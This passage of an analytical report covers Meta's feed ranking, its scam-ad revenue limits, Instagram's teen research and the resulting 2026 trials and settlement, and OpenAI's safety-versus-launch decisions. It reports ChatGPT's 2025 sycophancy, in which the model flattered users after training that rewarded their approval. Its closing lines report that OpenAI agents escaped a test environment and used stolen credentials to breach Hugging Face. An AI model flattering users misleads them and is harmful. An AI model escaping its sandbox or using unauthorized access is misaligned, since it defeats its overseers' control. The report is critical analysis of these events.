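The dates are less certain than the size of the fall. Talaga and colleagues link the drop in April 2022 to announcements Meta made later, in May and July. The unannounced demotion, which Zuckerberg had not yet ended, may explain the drop better. The recovery appears to start in December 2024, a month before Meta announced its reversal, although the margin of error includes the date of the announcement. The data also end five weeks after that announcement, during the first weeks of a new presidency.

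Low-quality outlets, which had usually drawn the most reactions, lost the most, until outlets of every quality received similar numbers. This seems to conflict with Facebook's finding that high-quality publishers suffered more, but both results could be right, because Facebook measured views during one period of heavy demotion and used its own ratings of publishers. In early 2025, only low- and medium-quality outlets recovered.

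Several publishers responded to the change by moving from politics and health to sensational crime stories, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's Chinese-language summary of the Journal's report. A company that stops rewarding anger about politics may therefore get more anger about crime. Courier Newsroom, which covered politics, published 14.5% more articles in October 2022 but still lost 42.5% of its reach on Facebook.

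### Had the researchers won?

The Journal described the removal of comments and shares from the ranking as a more aggressive version of what some researchers had been urging for years. Staff called the change "defensible" because it did not require Facebook to judge anyone's views. The change counts as "adopted in part" on the leverage scale.

Executives decided where to apply it, however, and for their own reasons. The researchers wanted to reduce misinformation and hostility wherever they appeared, while Zuckerberg and the board wanted less politics and fewer accusations of bias. Their heaviest demotion applied to accurate political reporting as well as lies. The company was also willing to let usage fall when it removed comments and shares from the ranking. In 2020 Zuckerberg had refused to let Stepanov extend a similar change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI),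 so his willingness to accept such losses evidently depended on how much he wanted the result. Research had some influence in June 2022, when Zuckerberg withdrew the demotion after staff had documented its effects, but those included user dissatisfaction, which the company would have cared about anyway.

### The reversal of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta ended its policy of showing people less politics and replaced its fact-checking programme with notes written by users. Joel Kaplan, whose department had blocked several integrity proposals before 2021, had just become chief global affairs officer and wrote the announcement, according to Daring Fireball (2025).

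Meta also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, Platformer reported in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab. Meta did so even though, according to Futurism's summary of the same reporting, its internal documents credited its hoax-detection systems with reducing the spread of hoaxes by more than 90%.

Ravi Iyer, who had worked on ranking at Meta for more than four years, argued in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025) that the end of fact-checking mattered less than it seemed, since one estimate found only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. He was more worried about whether Meta would again promote political posts based on the comments and shares they attracted. Meta had not made this clear, nor had it explained what would happen to the limits on long reshare chains that it had used in Ethiopia.

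Meta attributed the return of political content to feedback from users. The 2022 presentation supports that, since most users had wanted at least as much civic content as they saw. But it also listed misinformation among the main things people disliked, so it does not support dropping the penalties on hoaxes. Politics is a likelier explanation for that decision. Donald Trump was about to take office, and a few weeks earlier Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had accused Meta of being part of a "censorship cartel" and raised the possibility of a government review, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted.

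The Journal reported a more personal reason. In November 2023 Zuckerberg posted about his knee surgery and got little response, because Facebook was limiting all posts about health. According to The Daily Beast's *Mark Zuckerberg Scrapped Meta Policy After Knee Surgery Post Failed to Go Viral*, this experience led to the January announcement. The demotion did catch a harmless post, but the episode can hardly explain the timing of an announcement made 14 months later.

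### Fewer staff and automated reviews

Meta had also cut the staff working on these problems. More than 300 employees had worked on protecting the 2020 election, but by the 2022 midterms only about 60 focused mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Company-wide layoffs then eliminated the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Meta was spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on".

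Those last details come from internal documents that Reuters obtained, where Jeff Horwitz worked by then. The Reuters articles won a Pulitzer Prize and are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had since greatly expanded its staff working on scam advertisements.

In spring 2025 Meta began automating most of the product risk reviews that had let its risk assessors hold up a launch. Under the new procedure, as Allyn and Bond described it, a product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements.

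Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim of automating risk assessments was to "simplify decision-making". Meta said it had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Automation may well be better for routine changes, where human review adds little but delay. However, Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the internal documents showing that it was also considering automation for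 youth risk, AI safety and integrity. Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products for the European Union, which has stricter laws.

### A revenue limit on action against scams

Meta set its most explicit limit on safety work in advertising, where the cost of enforcement is easy to count. In late 2024 it projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned products. A more exact internal figure was 10.1%. Meta separately estimated that it earned $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which showed clear signs of fraud.

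Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be, and Meta would ban none. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads, through what it called "penalty bids". For example, if Meta subtracts $3 from a suspect's $10 bid for a slot, an honest business bidding $8 wins. A suspect willing to bid $12 still gets the slot but pays more than it would without the penalty. Stone said that tests of the policy showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue, which counts against the suspicion that Meta introduced it to make money.

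In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the 0.15% limit let the team give up $135 million in revenue. If scams and banned goods still brought in 10.1% of revenue, they were worth about $9.1 billion in that period. If Meta lost the full price of every advertisement it blocked, the team would reach the limit after stopping 1.5% of the forbidden advertising, or less if it also blocked legitimate advertisements by mistake. In practice, another advertiser often takes the empty slot. If the replacement paid 80% of the original price, the team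 could stop about 7.4%.

With an exchange rate between revenue and harm, such as the β in Tom Cunningham's memo, worse fraud would justify more enforcement, whereas a fixed budget for lost revenue stays the same however much fraud the team finds. A fixed budget also gives the team a reason to require near-certainty before banning anyone, because each mistaken ban uses up money that could have covered the ban of a real scammer. But it lets staff impose some losses without asking permission each time, which Facebook's ranking teams could rarely do.

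Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was "not a hard limit". The company called its 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but would not give a corrected figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Much of the first reduction, which was more than a quarter, would have had to come from measures that cost little revenue or fell outside the 0.15%.

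### Enforcement that worked, then stopped

Meta moved much faster with a special team, which cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Then, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", the company asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to be disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The reduction counts as "temporary" regardless of who decided to end the team's work.

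In May 2025 staff found that 800 advertising accounts linked to China had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts belonging to protected partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but wanted to check first that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

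Staff also knew of a broader remedy, checking the identity of every advertiser. They estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or 32 times the 0.15% limit. Where the law required the checks, scam advertisements fell by up to 29%, though Meta's system showed many of the blocked ones to people in other countries instead. Policy staff planned to announce worldwide checks in 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue already came from advertisers Meta considered verified.

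After Reuters published the first documents in November 2025, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December, citing the reporting, and Meta rejected the allegations. The European Commission formally asked the company how it managed the risks of scam advertisements, and a Commission spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance". Meta had already weighed the risk of regulatory action in a document from November 2024, which put its revenue from the legally riskiest scam advertisements at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

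## Instagram's research on teenagers and the trials, 2019–2026

Like Meta's advertising staff, researchers at Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, knew roughly what a safety measure would cost. In late 2019 they tested hiding the number of likes on posts to relieve pressure on teenagers, and the test indicated that this would reduce revenue by about 1%. The proposal, called Project Daisy, did not change the order of the feed, but the leaked files document it from the first surveys to the launch, as they do for very few ranking changes.

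### Project Daisy

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper by a Harvard team, uses Haugen's documents to reconstruct Instagram's project to hide like counts. In earlier Instagram research, 37% of teenagers gave the fear of getting too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post, so hiding the counts might reduce stress and persuade people to post more. According to internal documents, the project was also meant to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

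The prototype hid a post's like count from viewers but not from its author. Instagram gave this version to 12% of its monthly users worldwide from November 14 to December 25, 2019, and measured revenue and activity. In a separate six-week A/B test, researchers surveyed users about their well-being before the change and in the third and seventh weeks. They also interviewed users in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Japan.

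| Measure on Instagram | Change | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | −1.9% to −0.1% |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% | −0.25% to +0.13% |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% | −1.22% to −0.63% |
| Clicks per ad shown in the feed | −0.61% | −0.93% to −0.30% |

People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer of them. Users overall also opened the app less often and spent less time on it, although the drop among teenagers was not statistically significant. Both teenagers and adults gave fewer likes and comments. One interviewee gave a possible reason, saying that a meme with a hundred thousand likes might be worth reading but that they would scroll past the same meme without a count.

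The surveys found that people with the prototype cared less about likes, were less likely to compare their numbers with other people's, and were more likely to notice good effects on themselves and others. A later internal study surveyed about 100,000 people in March and April 2020 and attributed to Daisy a 2% reduction in negative social comparison, meaning how often people feel worse after comparing themselves with others.

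These figures allow a rough calculation of the exchange rate that Tom Cunningham called β. If Instagram counted revenue against social comparison, both in percentage changes, Daisy would pass when

2 × β > 1.0, or β > 0.5

Instagram would have to accept losing 0.5% of revenue for each 1% reduction in social comparison. The true revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%, so the threshold could lie between 0.05 and 0.95. A longer test would have narrowed that range, but someone would still have had to choose β.

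The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram and called the case for it "a judgment call". Their reasons for launching it included the enthusiasm of policy makers, journalists and academics, and the chance to define Instagram's values. The launch was to begin on March 3, 2020, with a publicity plan to ensure that "credit ladders up to the Facebook company".

The researchers recommended against hiding like counts on Facebook, where a test in Australia had given similar results for teenagers. Their stated reason was that likes were "not a top concern for people". Older users had hardly worried about likes before the test, and teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so a benefit confined to teenagers would barely show in an average over everyone. Facebook's revenue changed by −0.23%, give or take 2.29%, a range that runs from a loss larger than Instagram's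 to a gain of about 2%. Facebook could have hidden the counts for teenagers only, but the case study does not record anyone proposing that.

Instagram missed the March date. A follow-up document set out two options: launch Daisy after more research and some adjustments, or block the launch because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. The case study does not identify who postponed the launch. A former employee said nothing with Daisy's implications for advertising revenue would pass without approval from the senior team, "namely Mark". Revenue may not have been the only reason for the delay, since it began in the month the pandemic closed the company's offices.

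Instagram launched the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, and left it off by default. It explained that hiding the counts had helped some people and annoyed others, so users should choose. That argument is fair for adults who use like counts to find good posts, but much of the benefit to a teenager came from other people not seeing the number. If 5% of a teenager's 200 followers turn on the setting that hides other people's counts, the remaining 190 can still see how many likes the teenager's posts get. On the leverage scale, Daisy was both "delayed" and "weakened".

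### Filters, staffing and what Instagram recommends

Also in 2019, staff proposed disabling beauty filters, which alter the faces in people's photos. The case study, drawing on reporting by CNN, lists four senior supporters: Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram; Karina Newton, its policy chief; Fidji Simo, the head of the Facebook app; and Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president for product design. Academics and outside advisers also favoured the plan, but Zuckerberg rejected it. The outcome was "refused" despite support from several senior executives, whereas the integrity teams of 2017 had depended on Chris Cox to get them a hearing.

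A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury in 2026 that Zuckerberg dismissed her concerns about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. She added that the company's employees generally meant well on user safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. The case study gives no estimate of the cost of removing the filters. A ban would have taken a popular tool from everyone because of its effect on some users. Instagram later raised the same objection to hiding likes for all users.

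In August 2021 Zuckerberg turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying, for the stated reason that staffing was "too constrained". The decision didn't block any particular change, but a team without engineers cannot build the classifier or run the test that a later proposal would need.

Instagram's research also had implications for ranking. In December 2020, researchers surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries about how often posts made them feel worse about their bodies, then compared the answers with what people saw in the app. Posts about fashion, beauty and relationships were associated with feeling worse, as were posts by Western pop stars who emphasise their bodies. These topics made up a quarter of what users saw and a third of what teenage girls saw. Celebrities and other top accounts led people to compare themselves with others more than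 friends did, and teenage girls saw five posts from top accounts for every one from a friend.

Another internal update warned that people who looked for content about eating disorders would be shown more of it over time. Ranking by past behaviour normally has this effect, and here the people most at risk were also the most likely to trigger it.

Staff suggested more personalised recommendations, a separate feed for close friends and a "teen mode" with extra limits. The leaked research on teenagers contains 70 recommendations by the case study's count, but the case study covers the path from testing to launch for only one of them, Daisy. The others could have been adopted, refused or forgotten.

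Demoting the topics linked to appearance would have been a much larger change than Daisy. It would have affected a third of what teenage girls saw, whereas YouTube's cuts to borderline content affected at most about 3% of American viewing. The evidence was also weaker, because the survey could not show that fashion posts caused the bad feelings. Girls who already worry about their looks may seek out more fashion. Eating-disorder content was a better target for ranking because it was a narrower category and posed a more serious risk.

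### What the surveys could and could not show

The best-known sentence in the leaked research is "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". The finding comes from a survey that asked 22,410 users in six countries how Instagram affected problems they were having. Another study, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,503 people in Britain, found that most teenagers thought Instagram was good for their mental health, but that those who were dissatisfied with their lives were more negatively affected.

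The two results are compatible, since a product can help most of its users and harm a minority. But both depend on people judging how an app affects them, and nobody can observe how they would have felt without it. The case study notes that outside researchers at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere had found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. Meta's executives therefore had some reason to doubt the surveys. Unlike the outside researchers, though, Instagram could change the product for a random group of users and measure the effect, and Daisy showed that it could do this for well-being as well as revenue.

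Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram, argued that the company was measuring the wrong thing. A team there surveyed users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Béjar told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances during that period. He had emailed such findings to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and other executives in October 2021.

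Meta's published prevalence figures gave a much milder impression, but the two kinds of measurement need not conflict. If a share q of all views goes to harmful posts, and a person sees n posts, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Meta reported a prevalence of 0.02% for hate speech on Facebook. At that rate, someone who sees 1,000 posts in a week has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one hateful post, and someone who sees 5,000 has about a 63% chance, assuming such posts are spread evenly. Prevalence also leaves out a message from a stranger that breaks no rule but still frightens a child. A survey would count that message, though it would also count misunderstandings and posts that upset some people but not others. An integrity team with only the prevalence figure will struggle to show that anything is left to fix.

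### From internal research to evidence in court

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal's reports on Instagram, based on the leaked files, led a group of state attorneys general to investigate. In 2023, 29 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and nine attorneys general sued in their own states' courts. They alleged that Meta had designed features to addict children and had misled the public about the harm.

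Two rulings in 2026 helped the cases go forward. In April the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, does not automatically cover claims about a platform's own design. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind. In June US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' federal claims before trial. She found real disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026).

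Juries had begun to decide similar cases by then. In March a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a trial over harm to a young woman. The same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users.

Bryan Biedscheid, a judge in Santa Fe, then heard the second part of the New Mexico case without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim that states have traditionally used against problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. He also imposed, for five years, monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on contact with adults. Meta had argued that it did not interfere with any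 public right comparable to clean air, and that young people in the state also used other platforms. It said it would appeal.

Tennessee's trial opened on July 27. The state told the jury that Meta's employees had learned of the harm through a systematic research programme but that the public "warning never came", as reported in Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Meta's witnesses gave a different picture:

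- A safety executive could not "rule out" that some people become addicted to Instagram but saw evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.
- The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits (Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*).
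- In Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, the app's top data scientist says the goal was for teenagers to open the app more often, not to spend more time on it, while admitting that time was rising too.

The claim about profits may be true over several years, as Facebook's long experiment with quality measures suggested. But it doesn't describe well how the company handled Daisy, when a six-week fall in revenue became a possible reason to block the launch. A goal of more sessions is also not obviously safer for teenagers than a goal of more time, because an app can raise sessions by sending more notifications, including at night and during school.

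Internal Meta documents were central to the Tennessee case (Hall, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, 2026), but the jury did not decide it. Tennessee joined the settlement that Meta reached with most states in August.

The federal trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented their claims first. Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety and had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being. Mosseri testified late on August 25 and defended the company's progress on child safety and privacy. The settlement was announced the next morning, before Zuckerberg could testify, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

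Trials like these give companies a reason to study less, because prosecutors can't show a jury damaging survey results that a company never collected. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, said the company had already slowed research on children by adding legal reviews. This concern is serious, but it applies mainly to findings that a company keeps private while telling the public something milder. The states would have had a weaker deception case if Meta had published the surveys or acted on them. Failing to measure harm also hurts the business, because the company will miss problems that drive users away.

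Companies can also keep research out of court by routing it through lawyers, because attorney-client privilege usually keeps communications made to obtain legal advice confidential. At the hearing where she approved the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

### What Meta agreed to change

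The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The states value it at about $17.1 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion appears to include Texas, which negotiated separately. Florida and New Mexico did not join, according to News From The States.

Meta is certain to pay about $12.7 billion of its total, spread over ten years. That is about $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching amounts (Meta, 2026). The judge doubted that they would, since neither company was a party to the case. Scientific American quoted a more hopeful view, that both companies would rather join than face their own lawsuits.

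Several of the terms return to questions that Instagram's staff had raised years earlier. All of them apply to users under 18.

| Subject | What Meta had done | What it must do now |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Tested hiding them in 2019, made it optional in 2021 | Hide them by default |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Refused to remove beauty filters for everyone, later blocked surgery filters for teenagers | Keep them blocked and also block extreme makeup filters |
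| Breaks | Offered "Take a Break", an optional reminder to stop scrolling | Show prompts after 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Private accounts | Made them the default for teenagers on Instagram | Keep that default |
| Personalised feed | Ranked posts for each teenager | Let teenagers choose a feed without personal recommendations |

Descriptions of the like-count rule differ. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), calls it a ban on showing the numbers to anyone under 18. Meta describes a default that hides counts on both teenagers' own posts and other people's, while Massachusetts mentions only teenagers' own posts. As Meta describes it, the rule goes further than Daisy, which let authors see their own counts. Under all three descriptions, the default that Instagram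 declined to adopt in 2021 will now apply to teenagers, the group that benefited most clearly in both tests.

Teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they choose it or a parent requires it, so this term has the same weakness as Daisy's optional launch. Meta must also remind them of this choice, which may help a little. None of the announced terms changes the weights in the personalised feed or limits how many appearance-related posts it shows. Meta must keep its existing restrictions on harmful content and work to improve them, but the states, which had spent years arguing over addictive design, left most decisions about ranking to the company.

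They were stricter about time. Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, not counting direct messages, and Meta must block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these defaults. *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes a former Meta engineer who compared the daily limit to rationing alcohol or cigarettes by the hour. The limit also doesn't restrict the number of sessions, so a teenager could open Instagram 24 times a day for five minutes each. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours and at night, which bears more directly on the goal its data scientist had described.

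Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. This requirement works like a guardrail metric that executives cannot relax, although a fast answer may still be wrong. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years. Meta will share consenting users' data with a new research foundation that studies teenagers' well-being, so some research will no longer depend on the company's willingness to do it.

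Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would get around the parental controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But she declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak" and entered the consent judgment on August 26, according to the Daily Journal. The judgment makes the terms enforceable in court, but only by the participating governments. States with cases in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, still had to ask those courts for approval. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can continue to sue.

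### New Mexico's second case

On September 25 another Santa Fe jury found against Meta, in a case about what it had told users of all ages. The jurors decided that the company had wilfully misled people about subjects including misinformation, hate speech and their data. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* counts 26 falsehoods, some about Facebook's investigation of outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

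The jury found 43,899,720 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, as Hendricks reported in *Potential $219 billion penalty* (2026). That averages nearly 1.7 million violations for each falsehood, in a state of about two million people, so the total evidently reflects the number of users as well as the number of statements. According to KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026), the state asked for the maximum of $5,000 per violation. That would have come to about $219 billion.

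In October the amount was set at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)). That is nearly twice what Meta had guaranteed to all the states combined in the August settlement, and about an eighth of its 2025 revenue. In 2024 Meta had assumed that its riskiest scam advertisements would bring in more than any regulatory settlement would cost. A penalty that grows with the number of people misled makes that assumption much less safe. But the penalty is for false statements rather than harmful ranking, so a company could also reduce its risk by saying less about how its integrity work is going.

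## When safety findings met release decisions at AI labs, 2023–2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Some staff who tried the update beforehand thought something was off, but OpenAI launched it after users in an A/B test liked it. Of the known disputes at AI labs, this one most resembles those over Facebook's feed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. OpenAI gave its account in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

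### A reward for pleasing users

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. To make such an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate each answer, and the training process adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form, an answer's total reward is

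R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the rating from one signal, and each w is the weight OpenAI gives that signal. Facebook's value model adds up predicted likes and comments in the same way.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

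After the launch, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. The table uses invented ratings to show how a larger weight on approval could produce such an answer.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval has weight 0.2 | Total if approval has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the problems | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
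| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

OpenAI has not published the actual weights it uses in training. Facebook could change a weight and reorder everyone's feed almost at once, but OpenAI's weights shape the model's behavior through training, so the company has to retrain the model or go back to an older one to undo a bad choice.

### The testers and the A/B test

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff chatted with the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations covered mainly the harm a malicious user could do, and they could block a launch. OpenAI used tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test. The staff who checked for misuse therefore had something close to the authority to stop a launch, while those who judged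 the model's personality could only advise.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update, and the one that did best in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. Facebook's teams had pursued a similar goal.

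Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account was milder. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more worried about tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the testers' concern was much weaker by the time it reached the people making the decision.

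OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between trusting good test results and trusting the "subjective flags" of its testers, and that it launched because users had responded well. Neither OpenAI nor the two reporters said who made the final decision or how much daily use the company would have lost by waiting.

This A/B test was poorly suited to settling the dispute, even if it is not obviously foolish to trust thousands of users over a few colleagues with a vague feeling. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, and the test measured that same approval. Facebook had the same problem when it judged changes to meaningful social interactions (MSI) by their effect on MSI. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

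### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had made it clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in its second it called the launch "the wrong call".

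The testers' warning counts as "refused" on the leverage scale, since OpenAI shipped the update anyway and changed course only after its release. The company corrected itself within days, while Facebook took about 17 months to act on its data about angry reactions. However, the older version was also too flattering, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

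Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of these cases, and some people might have fallen ill without a chatbot. But OpenAI had little chance of noticing such cases, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

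After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. That would give the Model Behavior team's opinion more weight than it had in April, but OpenAI did not say who could block a launch.

The record for the rest of 2025 is mixed. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that it was cold. In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting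 with users. A memo linked in the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A growth target brings back the incentive behind the April decision, even if it does not break a promise to block bad launches. OpenAI already had evidence that more use was not always a good sign. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

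OpenAI also reconsidered an older restriction on adult content. In 2020, policy researchers at the company had worried about Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology whose users fell in love with their chatbots. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to offer erotic conversations to adults itself, while asking a new council of outside experts to study the effects.

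### An earlier promise about computing power

Safety staff at an AI lab need computing power to do their research, much as Instagram's well-being staff needed engineers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

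Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20% of computing power and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

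The promise was vague about how much the team should get each year, which made it hard to enforce. It was also less generous than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

The team may have lost ground for reasons beyond commercial pressure. Sutskever had joined the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The team then lacked the goodwill that a powerful sponsor normally brings, somewhat as Facebook's integrity staff did after Chris Cox left.

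### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and looked there for information they needed for a task.

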